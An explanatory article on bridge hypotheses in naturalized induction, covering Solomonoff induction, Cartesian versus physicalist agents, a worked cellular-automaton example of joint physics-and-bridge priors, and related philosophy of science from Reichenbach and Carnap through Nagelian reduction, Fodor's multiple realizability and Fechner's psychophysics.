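# Bridge hypotheses: linking an agent's percepts to its model of the physical world

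## Predicting percepts from a model of the physical world

A bridge hypothesis is a claim about which physical states, including states of an agent's own hardware, correspond to which items of the agent's data. The agent holds the claim with some probability and can revise it. The term comes from work on naturalized induction, the problem of designing a reasoner that learns about a world in which its own computation is a physical process. An agent is any system that takes in data, predicts what comes next and acts on its predictions, including robots and people. Philosophers have long asked how sensations relate to matter, and some of their answers bear on the problem, which also arises in engineering.

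A robot's camera gives it a grid of numbers between 0 and 255. The robot also has a theory of the room it is in, which describes where particles are, how they move, and how they absorb and emit light. This description doesn't include pixel values. The theory also covers the lens, light sensor and circuit that link the ceiling lamp to the number 200 in the robot's memory, but it describes them as more particles. It doesn't specify which pattern of charge the robot receives as "200". Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, calls this mismatch a type error, a programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of data.

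The mismatch interferes with learning. A percept is a piece of data that an agent updates on, in the agent's internal format; here it is a pixel value. A hypothesis is a possible account of how the data arise, and its prior is the probability the agent gives it before the next percept comes in. The likelihood is the probability of that percept if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. But a physical hypothesis, which describes the world's states and laws without mentioning the agent's percepts, gives no likelihood for a pixel value. The robot has to add a bridge rule, here a mapping from physical states to percepts. The physical hypothesis and the bridge rule form a joint hypothesis, and only together do they make predictions the robot can check.

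Some invented numbers show how the pair works. Suppose the robot is sure that the lamp is on and wants the probability of a high pixel value. If the camera gives high numbers for bright light, that probability is 0.9, allowing for noise. If the camera inverts the image, like a photographic negative, it is 0.1. The robot gives the first bridge a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, so the probability of a high value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. If the robot then receives a low value, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the first bridge from 0.8 to about 0.31, and the inverting camera becomes more probable. If the robot had been less sure that the lamp was on, it would have had to revise its beliefs about both the lamp and the camera.

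### Solomonoff induction

The best-known ideal of prediction avoids the mismatch by doing without a separate physical hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, published it in 1964. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would overcome shortcomings in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory. In Solomonoff's scheme, the data are a string of bits, and each hypothesis is a computer program that only has to print the string.

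Each program is a string of bits, and a program of n bits gets the weight 2^−n, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is the probability of producing that program with n flips of a fair coin. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, builds the prior by feeding random bits to a machine. The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a short description, since a few instructions will print them, while the record of a million coin flips almost always needs about a million bits.

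Suppose the percepts so far are 01010101. Program A prints 01 over and over, and takes 10 bits to write down. Program B prints 01 four times and then prints 1 for ever, and the additional instructions bring it to 14 bits. (The lengths are made up; real ones depend on the language.) The calculation goes like this:

1. Program A has the weight 2^−10, or 1/1,024, and program B has 2^−14, or 1/16,384. A starts out 16 times as heavy.
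2. The predictor compares each program's output with the data. Both programs print all eight bits correctly, so both stay in with their weights unchanged. A program that prints only zeros dropped out at the second bit.
3. For the ninth bit, A prints 0 and B prints 1. With only these two programs in play, the probability of a 0 is 16/17, or about 94 percent.
4. The ninth bit arrives and eliminates one of them. If it is a 1, program A is out, however short it was.

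Because A and B agreed on the eight bits, only their difference in length favored one over the other up to that point.

The full method runs the same calculation over every program. Let M(x) be the sum of 2^−length over all programs whose output begins with the data x, counting a program only if no shorter opening piece of it already prints x. This restriction keeps the sum from exceeding one. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the data with a 1 added at the end. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to a little less than one.

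Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, call the resulting prior "in some sense universal". More precisely, if a computable process generates the bits, even one with random elements, the predictions converge with probability one to the true probabilities, and the total error stays within a fixed bound. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue on grounds like these that the framework deserves far wider use in science than it gets.

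No computer can run it, though. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of no more than one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot itself be computable. In a comment on *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a reader who signs as gjm describes a finite stand-in that tries every program of up to N bits for up to N steps, but concedes that any useful version would need an absurd amount of computation.

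The dependence on a programming language matters more for bridge hypotheses. A translator program lets one language run the programs of another, so changing the language adds at most the length of the translator to any description. This result, the invariance theorem, is reassuring when the data run to billions of bits. It is much less reassuring when comparing two particular hypotheses because, as Sterkenburg points out, the difference between two languages on a given sequence can be any size. In the example above, a four-bit difference turned an even bet into 94 percent, and another language could remove or reverse that difference.

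Sterkenburg also doubts that the method vindicates Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. The convergence result holds because the mixture gives some positive weight to every computable source of data, and other ways of spreading the weight would give the same result. This doubt matters when two joint hypotheses predict the same percepts for ever, because no convergence theorem can then separate them. The agent has to rely on its preference for the shorter description, which is the part of the theory with the weakest proof.

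### Cartesian and physicalist agents

A Solomonoff predictor has hypotheses only about its stream of inputs. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, calls this kind of reasoner Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body can each exist without the other. A Cartesian agent treats itself as outside the world, exchanging signals with it.

In his illustration, one machine, Alice, is the agent, and another, Everett, is everything else. They take turns. Alice writes a bit, which appears on Everett's input tape, and Everett writes one back. Alice starts with four hypotheses, each at 25 percent: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies her last bit, or writes its opposite. She writes 1 and gets 1 back. "Always 1" and "copies" go to 50 percent each, and the other two go to zero. If Alice prefers to receive 1s, she will now write 1 forever, because under both remaining hypotheses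 she will get 1 back.

This is flawless learning, but none of the four hypotheses covers the case in which Everett erases Alice's working memory or smashes her. Adding hypotheses of the same kind does not help, because even if Alice considered every program, each would still be a rule for what Everett writes on her input tape. Bensinger contrasts her with people, who can easily imagine a pill that erases their memories.

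A Cartesian hypothesis can include the agent's hardware, but only by accident. A program that predicts the robot's camera well might do so by simulating the room, including a computer with a camera attached. The program would also need instructions for finding the camera's numbers in the simulation, which take additional bits. Nothing in the program would mark the simulated computer as the machine doing the predicting. In true Solomonoff induction, such a mark would be impossible because every hypothesis is computable and the predictor is not, so no hypothesis can contain all of it.

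One reader of *Building Phenomenological Bridges* replied that AIXI would already learn a bridge rule. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. According to the reader, it would find a function S(t) that gives the state of the world at time t, and a second function f that reads its inputs off that state. The function f is a bridge rule that nobody had to put in by hand. The same comment also raises a problem. If the inputs are stored in a row of capacitors, f may well be "the electric field at these points in space", which still has values after the capacitors are gone, so the agent would expect percepts from a computer that no longer exists.

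A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe a world in which the agent follows the same laws as everything else. According to *naturalized induction*, a reference entry on the web forum LessWrong, a reasoner should be able to treat itself, its data and even its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in. Suppose someone puts a strong magnet next to the disk on which the robot keeps its records. A physicalist robot can work out what the magnet does to the disk. Using a bridge hypothesis that links states of the disk to its memories, it can then infer that its later beliefs will be unreliable, even if it has never lost a record.

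Alice technically has a bridge rule too. It pairs an output of 0 from the environment with a percept of 0, and an output of 1 with a percept of 1. But this rule is an axiom with no alternatives, and no evidence can change it. The physicalist agent spreads its probability over many bridge hypotheses, including some in which its percepts change in kind or stop.

V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's post, questioned how deep the distinction goes, since an agent like Alice can also foresee its own destruction, as a state of the world in which it can never again gain reward. Bensinger agreed that it can, and added that if some crude patch made a Cartesian agent behave well, there would be no need to give up Solomonoff induction. He was not confident that such a patch exists, because an agent must know a lot about the physical conditions for its own computation, not just when it will die. V_V replied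 that the distinction might not be fundamental, because a smart enough learner will include a model of itself if that improves its predictions. People, V_V argued, start out as intuitive dualists but learn that drugs and brain injuries change how they think. This comparison seems weaker than it first appears, because nobody has shown that people revise their views about their own minds using hypotheses confined to their input stream.

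### Where the proposal came from

The proposal began on Facebook, where Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his thoughts on the problem and answered questions for several hours. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Rob Bensinger then turned the Facebook material into a series of posts, with heavy comments from Yudkowsky and others on the drafts. According to a note under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, they divided the work this way because the group wanted to write up its open problems while using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible.

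The original Facebook posts are gone, but part of the discussion survives in the comments on that first post. Several participants asked whether Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already solved the problem in a 2012 paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which places the agent inside its environment. Yudkowsky thought they hadn't. He regarded their model as basically Cartesian because the agent still had its own tape and the equations contained no bridging laws. Joshua Fox objected that the separate tape was only an aid to discussion and that the environment could use it like any other stretch of memory. Both may be right, because letting the environment overwrite the agent determines what can happen to the agent but doesn't explain how the agent could come to know about it.

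*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (December 2013) named the problem naturalized induction and proposed bridge hypotheses as part of the answer, using a toy world of coloured tiles as its example. LessWrong (2014) dates Bensinger's first version of the reference entry to 26 January, and the remaining posts came out between 25 January and 18 March 2014. These posts offered no finished algorithm, and Bensinger wrote that even a formal account of how bridge hypotheses should work in principle was still an open problem. The series collected on Bensinger's sequence page ends with Nate Soares's more technical *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (January 2015).

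The proposal leaves open what a bridge hypothesis contains, how it relates to the bridge laws that philosophers have discussed, and whether an agent could manage without one. If an agent does need one, its designers need a way to represent bridges and learn them from data, although the same percepts may fit one physics with a simple bridge and another with a complicated one. Human brains face a version of this task whenever the link between the senses and the world changes, and experiments show how they cope. Specifying which part of a world is the observer also takes bits, which may distort the agent's predictions. A more basic question is when a physical system runs a given computation at all, for which infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory from 2021, proposes a formal test. If an agent acts on its beliefs, its bridge also determines what it protects, which could be the world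 or only its own sensors.

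## What a bridge hypothesis says

The robot with the ceiling lamp was sure about the lamp and had only two bridges to choose between, but an agent usually has to work out its bridge and the laws of its world together, from the same data. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* gives an example small enough to check by hand. An imaginary agent, Cai, receives colours in groups of four, and every colour is cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y). So far it has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it must predict the fifth group.

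Cai assumes its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change state in steps, where each tile's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours'. It assumes that the grid is three tiles by three, that each tile is white, black or grey, and that tiles affect each other across edges but not across corners. It also assumes that it is the black tile in the middle, so it has direct contact with four tiles and can only infer the states of the corner tiles. Cai "believes" all this in the sense that it weighs predictions and picks actions as though these assumptions were true.

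Since there are four colours in each group and four neighbouring tiles, Cai supposes that the first colour comes from the tile to its south, the second from the west, the third from the north and the last from the east. This is already part of a bridge rule, because it links a row of colours to tiles arranged around a centre. Cai still has to work out which colour goes with which state, and what laws the tiles obey.

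### Two explanations of sixteen colours

The simplest guess is that black tiles give cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta, and that the world's one law is that adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, so a grey tile next to a white one turns white and a white tile next to a grey one turns grey. Suppose the bottom row is black, the east tile is grey and everything else around Cai is white. The first group should then be CYYM, which is what Cai receives. The grey moves up into the top-right corner, where Cai can't perceive it, so the second group should be CYYY, which is also correct. From the corner the grey spreads to the north and east tiles at once, so the third group should be CYMM. But Cai receives CYCM, with cyan instead of magenta from the north tile.

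Cai can fix this by changing the law or by changing the bridge.

Hypothesis A changes the law so that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the opposite side turns black instead of grey. That makes the north tile black in the third group, so cyan is right. In the fourth group the north is yellow again, so A needs another rule that a black tile between two white ones turns white. But Cai is a black tile that sometimes has white tiles to its east and west, and this rule would turn it white. So A also needs an exception that keeps a black tile black if it touches a third white tile.

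Hypothesis B keeps the one simple law and changes the bridge. Grey tiles still give magenta, except to the north, where they give cyan, as black tiles do.

Running both sets of rules forward gives the table below. The bottom row and Cai are black throughout, and any other tile not listed is white.

| Group | Colours | World under A | World under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | east grey | east grey |
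| 2 | CYYY | top-right grey | top-right grey |
| 3 | CYCM | north black, east grey | north grey, east grey |
| 4 | CYYY | top-right grey | top-left and top-right grey |
| 5 | still to come | north black, east grey: CYCM | west, north and east grey: CMCM |

Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours, but they disagree about the fifth group, in which the west tile gives yellow under A and magenta under B. By then they also disagree about the top-left corner, which Cai never perceives. Under B the north tile really was grey in the third group, so grey spread from it into that corner and then to the west tile. A small exception about how the north tile looks has changed what Cai believes about a hidden part of its world, and therefore what it expects to perceive next.

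### What a bridge costs

Until the fifth group comes in, Cai can only go by its priors. Suppose it weights each joint hypothesis as Solomonoff induction weights programs, halving the weight for every bit. The bit counts here are invented:

| | Physics | Bridge | Total | Total with bridge bits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Hypothesis B | 22 | 24 | 46 | 70 |

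B's bridge is 14 bits longer than A's, but its physics is 18 bits shorter. B is therefore four bits shorter overall, so Cai favours it by 2^4, or 16 to 1. If these are the only two hypotheses, Cai expects magenta from the west with a probability of about 94 percent.

Now suppose that Cai's designers count each bridge bit double. A then comes to 60 bits and B to 70, so Cai favours A by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. The probability of magenta drops below a tenth of a percent, though Cai has the same data and the same two hypotheses. If each bridge bit counts as w physics bits, the hypotheses tie when 40 + 10w = 22 + 24w, so any w above about 1.29 favours A.

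An agent could end up with a bad complexity penalty for bridge hypotheses without anyone intending it. If one program contains both the physics and the bridge, every bit naturally counts the same. But an agent that stores them separately, perhaps in two different languages, needs a rule for weighing bits of one against bits of the other, and a language that expresses exceptions clumsily would increase the penalty on B's bridge. Bensinger's follow-up post of January 2014, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, lists this among the risks of drawing a permanent line between the two kinds of hypothesis.

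One reader of the original post asked whether the problem reduces to spreading probability over hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. It does for Cai's first four groups. The fifth group will rule out at least one of the two hypotheses, so a badly chosen prior leads Cai to make one bad prediction. Other pairs of hypotheses make the same predictions for much longer, and some do so forever, in which case the prior permanently determines which one Cai favors.

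Giving bridge bits zero weight is worse, because the bridges can then fit any data. Bensinger's example is a universe that consists of a single apricot. Each of its atoms gets a separate bridge to some complex experience, so one atom goes with Cai's first group of colours, another with the second, and so on. The physics is very simple, but the bridges are in effect a list of everything Cai has ever perceived.

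Counting the bits in the list solves this, although not immediately. Picking one colour out of three takes about 1.6 bits, so a list of Cai's sixteen colours takes about 25, which is fewer than either A or B needs on the invented figures. But the list grows by more than six bits with every group, while A and B stay the same length. By the eighth group the list alone takes about 51 bits, which is more than either A or B takes in full. The list also gives Cai no reason to expect one colour over another in the ninth group.

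If the agent penalizes each bit of a bridge hypothesis too heavily, it ends up with a model of a world that looks just like its percepts. Bensinger writes the bridge for such a world as {exists(x) ↔ experiences(y,x)}, which means that a thing x exists exactly when the agent y experiences it. In Cai's case, the universe could be a row of four coloured patches that shows CYYM once and then alternates between CYYY and CYCM. It would have no tiles, no hidden corners and no Cai. This hypothesis would make the same predictions as A for ever, so no later colour could distinguish the two.

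For a stream as repetitive as Cai's, the row of patches might be the shortest description, but this kind of description would work badly for the robot. As the robot walks around the room, the bright patch in its camera image shrinks, slides off the edge and comes back when the robot turns round. Laws about patches would have to cover each of these changes separately, whereas a description of one lamp in one room, seen through a moving camera, accounts for them all and is much shorter. So there is a good case for including some bridge, but it has to simplify the physics enough to make up for the length it adds.

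### Bridges to hardware, decisions and memory

A and B both link neighbouring tiles to colours, so their bridges run from the environment to percepts. Neither describes how Cai works. Cai's computations are too complicated for a single black tile to carry out, so either they happen outside the world Cai has pictured, or that world has much more fine structure than Cai thinks. To predict its own behaviour, Cai will also need a bridge from its own hardware to its percepts.

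The two kinds of bridge can make the same predictions for years and then make different ones. "A grey tile to the west gives magenta" holds as long as Cai's senses work normally. If someone rewires Cai, only a bridge to the hardware can predict what the grey tile will look like afterwards.

An agent might find such a bridge by experiment. One reader imagined an AI that tampers with a laptop and notices that flipping a certain bit makes the AI see blue. After enough such experiments, the AI could reasonably guess that the laptop is itself. People had to learn about their own brains in a similarly indirect way. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood. Later investigators opened the skulls of people who looked like them and examined the tissue under a microscope, which they already trusted to magnify small things. They found a mesh of connected cells and concluded that it did their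 thinking. Every step relied on an ordinary bridge from the environment to the senses.

The self-model will always be incomplete, because an agent that represented itself in full would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end. A reader called this obviously false because of quines, programs that print their own source code. Another replied that the source code leaves out the contents of the registers and memory and the voltages in the circuits. That reply seems right for bridges, because a bridge to the hardware is about those voltages.

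Percepts can also come from inside the agent. Bensinger counts any internal fact that an agent uses to revise its beliefs, such as a sense of how much memory is in use. If the robot senses that it is using eight gigabytes, it can rule out every world in which no copy of it has that much memory. A person who longs to have children could, in principle, infer from that longing alone that evolution produced their mind. Introspection and cameras can both be wrong, but both provide evidence to the extent that they correlate with the state of the world.

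A bridge hypothesis can also link a decision to its physical effect. The robot's decision to raise its arm is a code it sends to a motor. Its belief that this code raises the arm is a bridge hypothesis, which becomes false if a mechanic reconnects the motor backwards.

These examples all treat the bridge as a chain of causes. Light reaches the sensor, which releases a charge, which changes the memory. Such a chain can be interrupted partway, for example by covering the lens. But a bridge hypothesis may instead claim that the percept "200" is identical to a certain pattern of charge in the robot's memory. Then no causal chain connects the two, and anything that produces the pattern produces the percept, with or without a lamp. A more cautious hypothesis claims only that the pattern and the percept occur together, and leaves open why. Philosophers of science have had a similar argument over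 the bridge principles that Ernest Nagel used to connect one theory's terms with another's.

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* adds some less obvious cases. A bridge hypothesis can link two senses without mentioning physics, as in "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate", the compound that smells of bananas. It can be about another agent's experiences. It can also link physical states to beliefs that nobody is conscious of having, for which Bensinger suggests the name "functional bridge hypothesis". For an agent that can die or lose consciousness, a complete bridge has to include the physical conditions under which the agent has no percepts. The agent has to get this part right in advance, because it can't revise its hypotheses after it dies.

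Personal identity may also involve a bridge hypothesis, as one reader suggested. If you expect to have the experiences of the person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow, you are linking your future percepts to a particular body. Yudkowsky had earlier considered whether he could resolve to count only lottery winners as his future self. Readers answered that he would still wake up, find that he had lost and remember making the resolution. A bridge hypothesis can be wrong, and deciding to believe a different one doesn't change what the agent will perceive.

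### Fixed and revisable bridges

Even a bridge hypothesis that takes only one bit to specify is a claim about how percepts relate to physics, and it can be wrong. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* considers an AI that can break its visual field down into ones and zeros. The AI looks at itself under a microscope and sees that its transistors have two states, positive and negative voltage. It then only has to settle whether positive voltage corresponds to 1 or to 0, and it could get this backwards.

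Describing the world in the same terms as the percepts doesn't remove the type error. Cai could suppose that its tiles are cyan, yellow and magenta instead of white, black and grey, but a perceived cyan would still differ from a hypothetical cyan on a tile, because the percept is data and the hypothetical color is part of a theory that the data may count against. In the follow-up post, Bensinger traces the difference in type to this difference in function. He argues that even if a percept had exactly the form of some basic physical fact, the agent couldn't be certain that the fact was basic, and would have to consider theories in which something smaller underlies it.

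Bensinger rejects bridge axioms, which are bridges that designers build into an agent and that it can't revise, like the rule Alice has for Everett's bits. He argues that the designers don't have the knowledge they would be building in. They aren't infinitely confident in quantum field theory, or in their account of how the machine's percepts arise from its circuits, and preventing the machine from revising these beliefs wouldn't make the designers better informed. When a reader proposed telling an AI "this laptop is you", much as children learn that they think with their brains, the reply was that this would be fine as a hypothesis but not as an axiom.

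The damage is easiest to see when hardware changes. Suppose a technician accidentally reverses the robot's camera signal. On the earlier figures, a low reading in bright light is nine times as likely from a reversed camera as from a normal one. If the robot starts out 99 percent sure its camera is normal and knows the lamp is on, each low reading multiplies the odds of a reversed camera by nine. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a normal camera, fall to 11 to 1 after one low reading and to about even after two, and are about 7 to 1 in favour of a reversed camera after three.

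A robot with a bridge axiom starts out 100 percent certain that its camera isn't reversed. The reversed camera has probability zero, and multiplying zero by nine any number of times gives zero. The robot therefore has to explain the readings by something in the room, such as a failed lamp or a strange lamp that darkens things when it is on. Each new reading makes its model of the physical world worse.

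In the discussion under *Bridge Collapse*, the commenter glomerulus argued that an agent can recover from a prior that is somewhat too high but not from a prior of zero. An AI that could gather plenty of information might start out 99 percent sure that the sky was orange and correct itself in an instant. Bensinger agreed that an agent with sensible priors could safely consider silly ideas, but he doubted that designers could safely let it consider everything. They have to check the prior before they switch the AI on, and this gets harder as the hypotheses it covers get stranger. He thought an AI's range of hypotheses might in some respects have to be narrower than a person's.

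Leaving a bridge out of the agent's range has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so the limits of the range act something like an axiom in any agent that people can build. This weakens the contrast between axioms and hypotheses. The advantage of revisable bridges depends on whether the range covers the changes that actually happen. It should cover a reversed camera, which is easy to foresee. Bensinger's harder case is an agent that extends its visual system onto new hardware and gets a new kind of percept, for which its designers may not have supplied a bridge.

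Revisable bridges can also be a weakness. Another reader worried that some creatures would profit from misleading Cai about how its percepts connect to the world, and an agent that learns its bridge from data can learn a false one from data someone else supplies. A fixed bridge would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop someone from fooling the agent by holding a photograph in front of its camera. An agent that couldn't doubt its camera would be even less likely to notice the deception.

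## Bridge laws in philosophy of science and philosophy of mind

In the 1920s, philosophers were already arguing about whether the bridge between geometry and measurement is an axiom or a hypothesis. Einstein's general theory of relativity describes space as curved, and Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, asked what sort of measurement could show this. Mathematical geometry doesn't refer to rods or light rays, so before physicists can test it, they have to decide, for instance, that the path of a light ray counts as a straight line and that a certain rod in Paris counts as one metre. Reichenbach (1957) called such decisions coordinative definitions in *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, first published in German in 1928.

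Suppose surveyors find that 600 rods fit along the edge of a circle with a radius of 100 rods, when Euclid's geometry gives 628. They may conclude that space is curved. But they could also keep Euclid's geometry and suppose that a force stretches every rod by about 5 percent when it lies along the edge, so that fewer fit. If the force stretches steel, wood and glass equally, comparing one rod with another won't reveal it. Reichenbach argued that nobody can find out whether a rod keeps its length when it is moved, so the assumption that it does is a convention. Once the surveyors adopt this convention, the shape of space is a matter of fact, and their count of 600 is evidence against Euclid's geometry.

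According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*, Reichenbach thought that observation tests the physics, the coordinative definitions and the mathematical geometry together. A joint hypothesis has the same structure, except that Reichenbach treated one part as a convention, which people choose and can't be mistaken about. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the convention covers only what no comparison could reveal. Surveyors who notice that steel rods grow in the sun and wooden ones don't, for example, will correct for it.

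Rudolf Carnap, whose theory of induction Solomonoff had hoped to improve on, took a similar view of theoretical vocabulary in general. He held that correspondence rules link theoretical terms like "temperature" and "electron" to things people can observe, such as the height of a mercury column. These rules interpret the terms only partially. In *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism*, Friedman traces this idea to a monograph Carnap published in 1939. The list of rules is never complete, because a new instrument brings a new rule for the same quantity.

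Feigl's *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967; first published in 1958 without the postscript) gives a medical example. Doctors first diagnosed general paresis, a brain disease, by its symptoms. Once its cause was found to be a bacterium, they could look for the bacterium in nerve tissue, and they would now diagnose the disease in a patient who had the bacterium there but lacked many of the usual symptoms. The discovery led them to change the rules for applying the term, but they were still talking about the same disease.

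Frederick Suppe's *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?* cites two standard objections to the received view, from Hilary Putnam, Peter Achinstein and others. They object that nobody has made the idea of partial interpretation precise enough, and that nobody has found a satisfactory line between observational and theoretical terms. A speck under a microscope, for example, could count as observed or as theoretical. Feigl thought that where to draw the line was a matter of convenience, but that we have to draw it somewhere. He also argued that it matters little which senses a scientist starts from. Someone born blind and deaf could in principle work out all of astronomy with photoelectric cells and pointers read by touch, and would arrive at the same physics through different bridge laws.

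### Nagel's account of reduction

Bridge laws also connect one theory with another. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the American philosopher Ernest Nagel set two conditions for reducing a theory to a more basic one. Connectability requires additional assumptions that link each term found only in the reduced theory to terms in the basic theory. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the basic theory and these assumptions. Marko Tešić notes that the standard example is the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics.

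The law for thin gases illustrates a small part of that reduction. In thermodynamics, the law is pV = NkT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Mechanics describes the same gas as N molecules moving in a box. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall at speed v and bounces straight back changes its momentum by 2mv. In a cubical box with sides of length L, it returns to the same wall after a time of 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Molecules move in all directions, so on average only a third of v² comes from motion perpendicular to any one wall. Adding up the forces and dividing by the area of the wall gives pV = (2/3)NE, where E is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule.

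This looks like the gas law, but it doesn't contain T, and further mechanics can't introduce it. Substituting the bridge law E = (3/2)kT gives pV = NkT, so both of Nagel's conditions hold for the gas law. At 300 kelvin, about 27 °C, the mean energy is 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule, and doubling that energy doubles the temperature.

E = (3/2)kT is partly a convention and partly an empirical claim. If it were just a definition of temperature, as someone could object, the derivation would tell us nothing new about heat. Feigl reports that Nagel considered a similar objection about pressure. If "pressure" means the total push of the molecules, it is trivially true that the molecules cause it, but if it means what a pressure gauge measures, somebody had to discover the connection. In the case of temperature, the international system of units has defined the kelvin since 2019 by giving k an exact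 value, so no experiment can now show that k is slightly different. That convention sets the size of a degree, but the claim that thermometer readings rise in step with the energy of molecules could still have turned out false.

If a bridge law is an empirical claim, it may report a correlation between two things, such as temperature and mean energy, or claim that they are one thing under two names. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, pointed out that correlations wouldn't satisfy a physicalist, because if pain merely accompanies a certain brain event, pain might not be physical. Many philosophers have therefore read bridge laws as discovered identities, like that of the morning star with the evening star. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, by Michael Esfeld, Christian Sachse and Patrice Soom, treats bridge laws as links between concepts and denies that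 they are laws of nature. All these readings give the same derivation and the same predictions about gases, so no experiment on gases can distinguish them.

### Changed meanings and corrected laws

Paul Feyerabend objected in 1962 that terms change meaning from one theory to the next. In classical thermodynamics heat never flows by itself from a cold body to a hot one, but in statistical mechanics it can, though this is so improbable that nobody will ever see it. The "temperature" derived from statistical mechanics therefore obeys different laws from the "temperature" of classical thermodynamics. Also, if the old theory is strictly false, a true theory can't entail it.

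In 1967, Kenneth Schaffner proposed deriving a corrected version of the old theory that closely resembles it, so a reduction can succeed even if the old theory is false. For example, Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. Newton's theory contradicts this, since gravity is about 0.3 percent weaker 10 kilometres up than at the ground. But Newton's theory does imply that acceleration is nearly constant near the ground, which also explains why Galileo's measurements came out as they did.

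Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend a general version of this model. They argue that its alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or are real philosophical questions that don't refute it. One such question is how close the resemblance has to be, which Schaffner's answer leaves open. Feyerabend's point about meaning seems weaker in practice, because physicists use the same thermometers to test both theories.

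*Confirmation and reduction* (2011), by the same three philosophers, uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of which claims depend on which, to show that after a reduction each theory confirms the other. In an invented example, mechanics has a probability of 0.6. The bridge makes thermodynamics 0.9 probable if mechanics is true and 0.4 probable if it is false. An experiment then gives a result that has a probability of 0.8 if thermodynamics is true and 0.4 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of mechanics rises from 0.6 to about 0.67, even though no one has observed any molecules. Without the bridge, thermodynamics would be equally probable whether or not mechanics was true, and the result would leave mechanics at 0.6.

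### One kind of thing, many physical bases

Fodor himself objected to connectability. He took Gresham's law, "bad money drives out good", and asked what a bridge from "monetary exchange" to physics would look like. People can exchange money using strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signed cheques. Fodor granted that each exchange is a physical event, but he thought a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated cases joined by "or". Even a list of every exchange in history wouldn't be a law, because it would leave out kinds of money that people could have invented but didn't. He expected psychology to be like economics, since different nerve cells, or an automaton with no nerve cells, might produce the same psychological state. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.

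One reply is to let a bridge statement list alternative physical states. In an example from William Jaworski, a creature is in pain if and only if it has c-fibre firing or q-fibre firing. Fodor had anticipated this reply, and he accepted such statements as true but denied that they were laws. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but he didn't think it was a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate production or heat. His view also explains why the laws of psychology and economics have exceptions when those of physics may have none. If one of the listed physical states does not bring about any of the usual effects, the higher-level law fails in that case, but every physical law still holds.

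Another reply is to reduce locally, with a separate bridge for each kind of system. Temperature itself seems to need this. In a hot solid, much of the energy is in the stretched bonds between atoms, and a cavity that holds only radiation has a temperature but no molecules. Physicists don't consider the need for separate bridges a failure of reduction. However, statistical mechanics also has a single definition of temperature that covers all these cases, in terms of how a system's entropy changes with its energy, and nobody has a comparable definition for money or pain.

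Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, also rejects Fodor's conclusion and claims that one of the argument's premises leads to a reductionist thesis. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, set a stricter test for multiple realization, counting a case only if it is incompatible with theories that identify mental states with brain states. Minor differences between two brains presumably wouldn't qualify.

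### From matter to experience

Psychologists had been measuring a bridge from matter to experience for a century before Nagel's book. Ernst Weber had found that the smallest difference in weight people can feel is roughly a fixed fraction of the weight. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need a difference of about 4 grams at 200. Dzhafarov and Colonius describe how Gustav Fechner, who coined the word "psychophysics", turned the subject into a mathematical theory. On the usual account, he assumed that each barely noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation, which gives a logarithmic law, S = c log(I/I₀), where S is the strength of the sensation, I is the intensity of the stimulus, I₀ is the intensity of the faintest stimulus a person can detect, and c is a constant.

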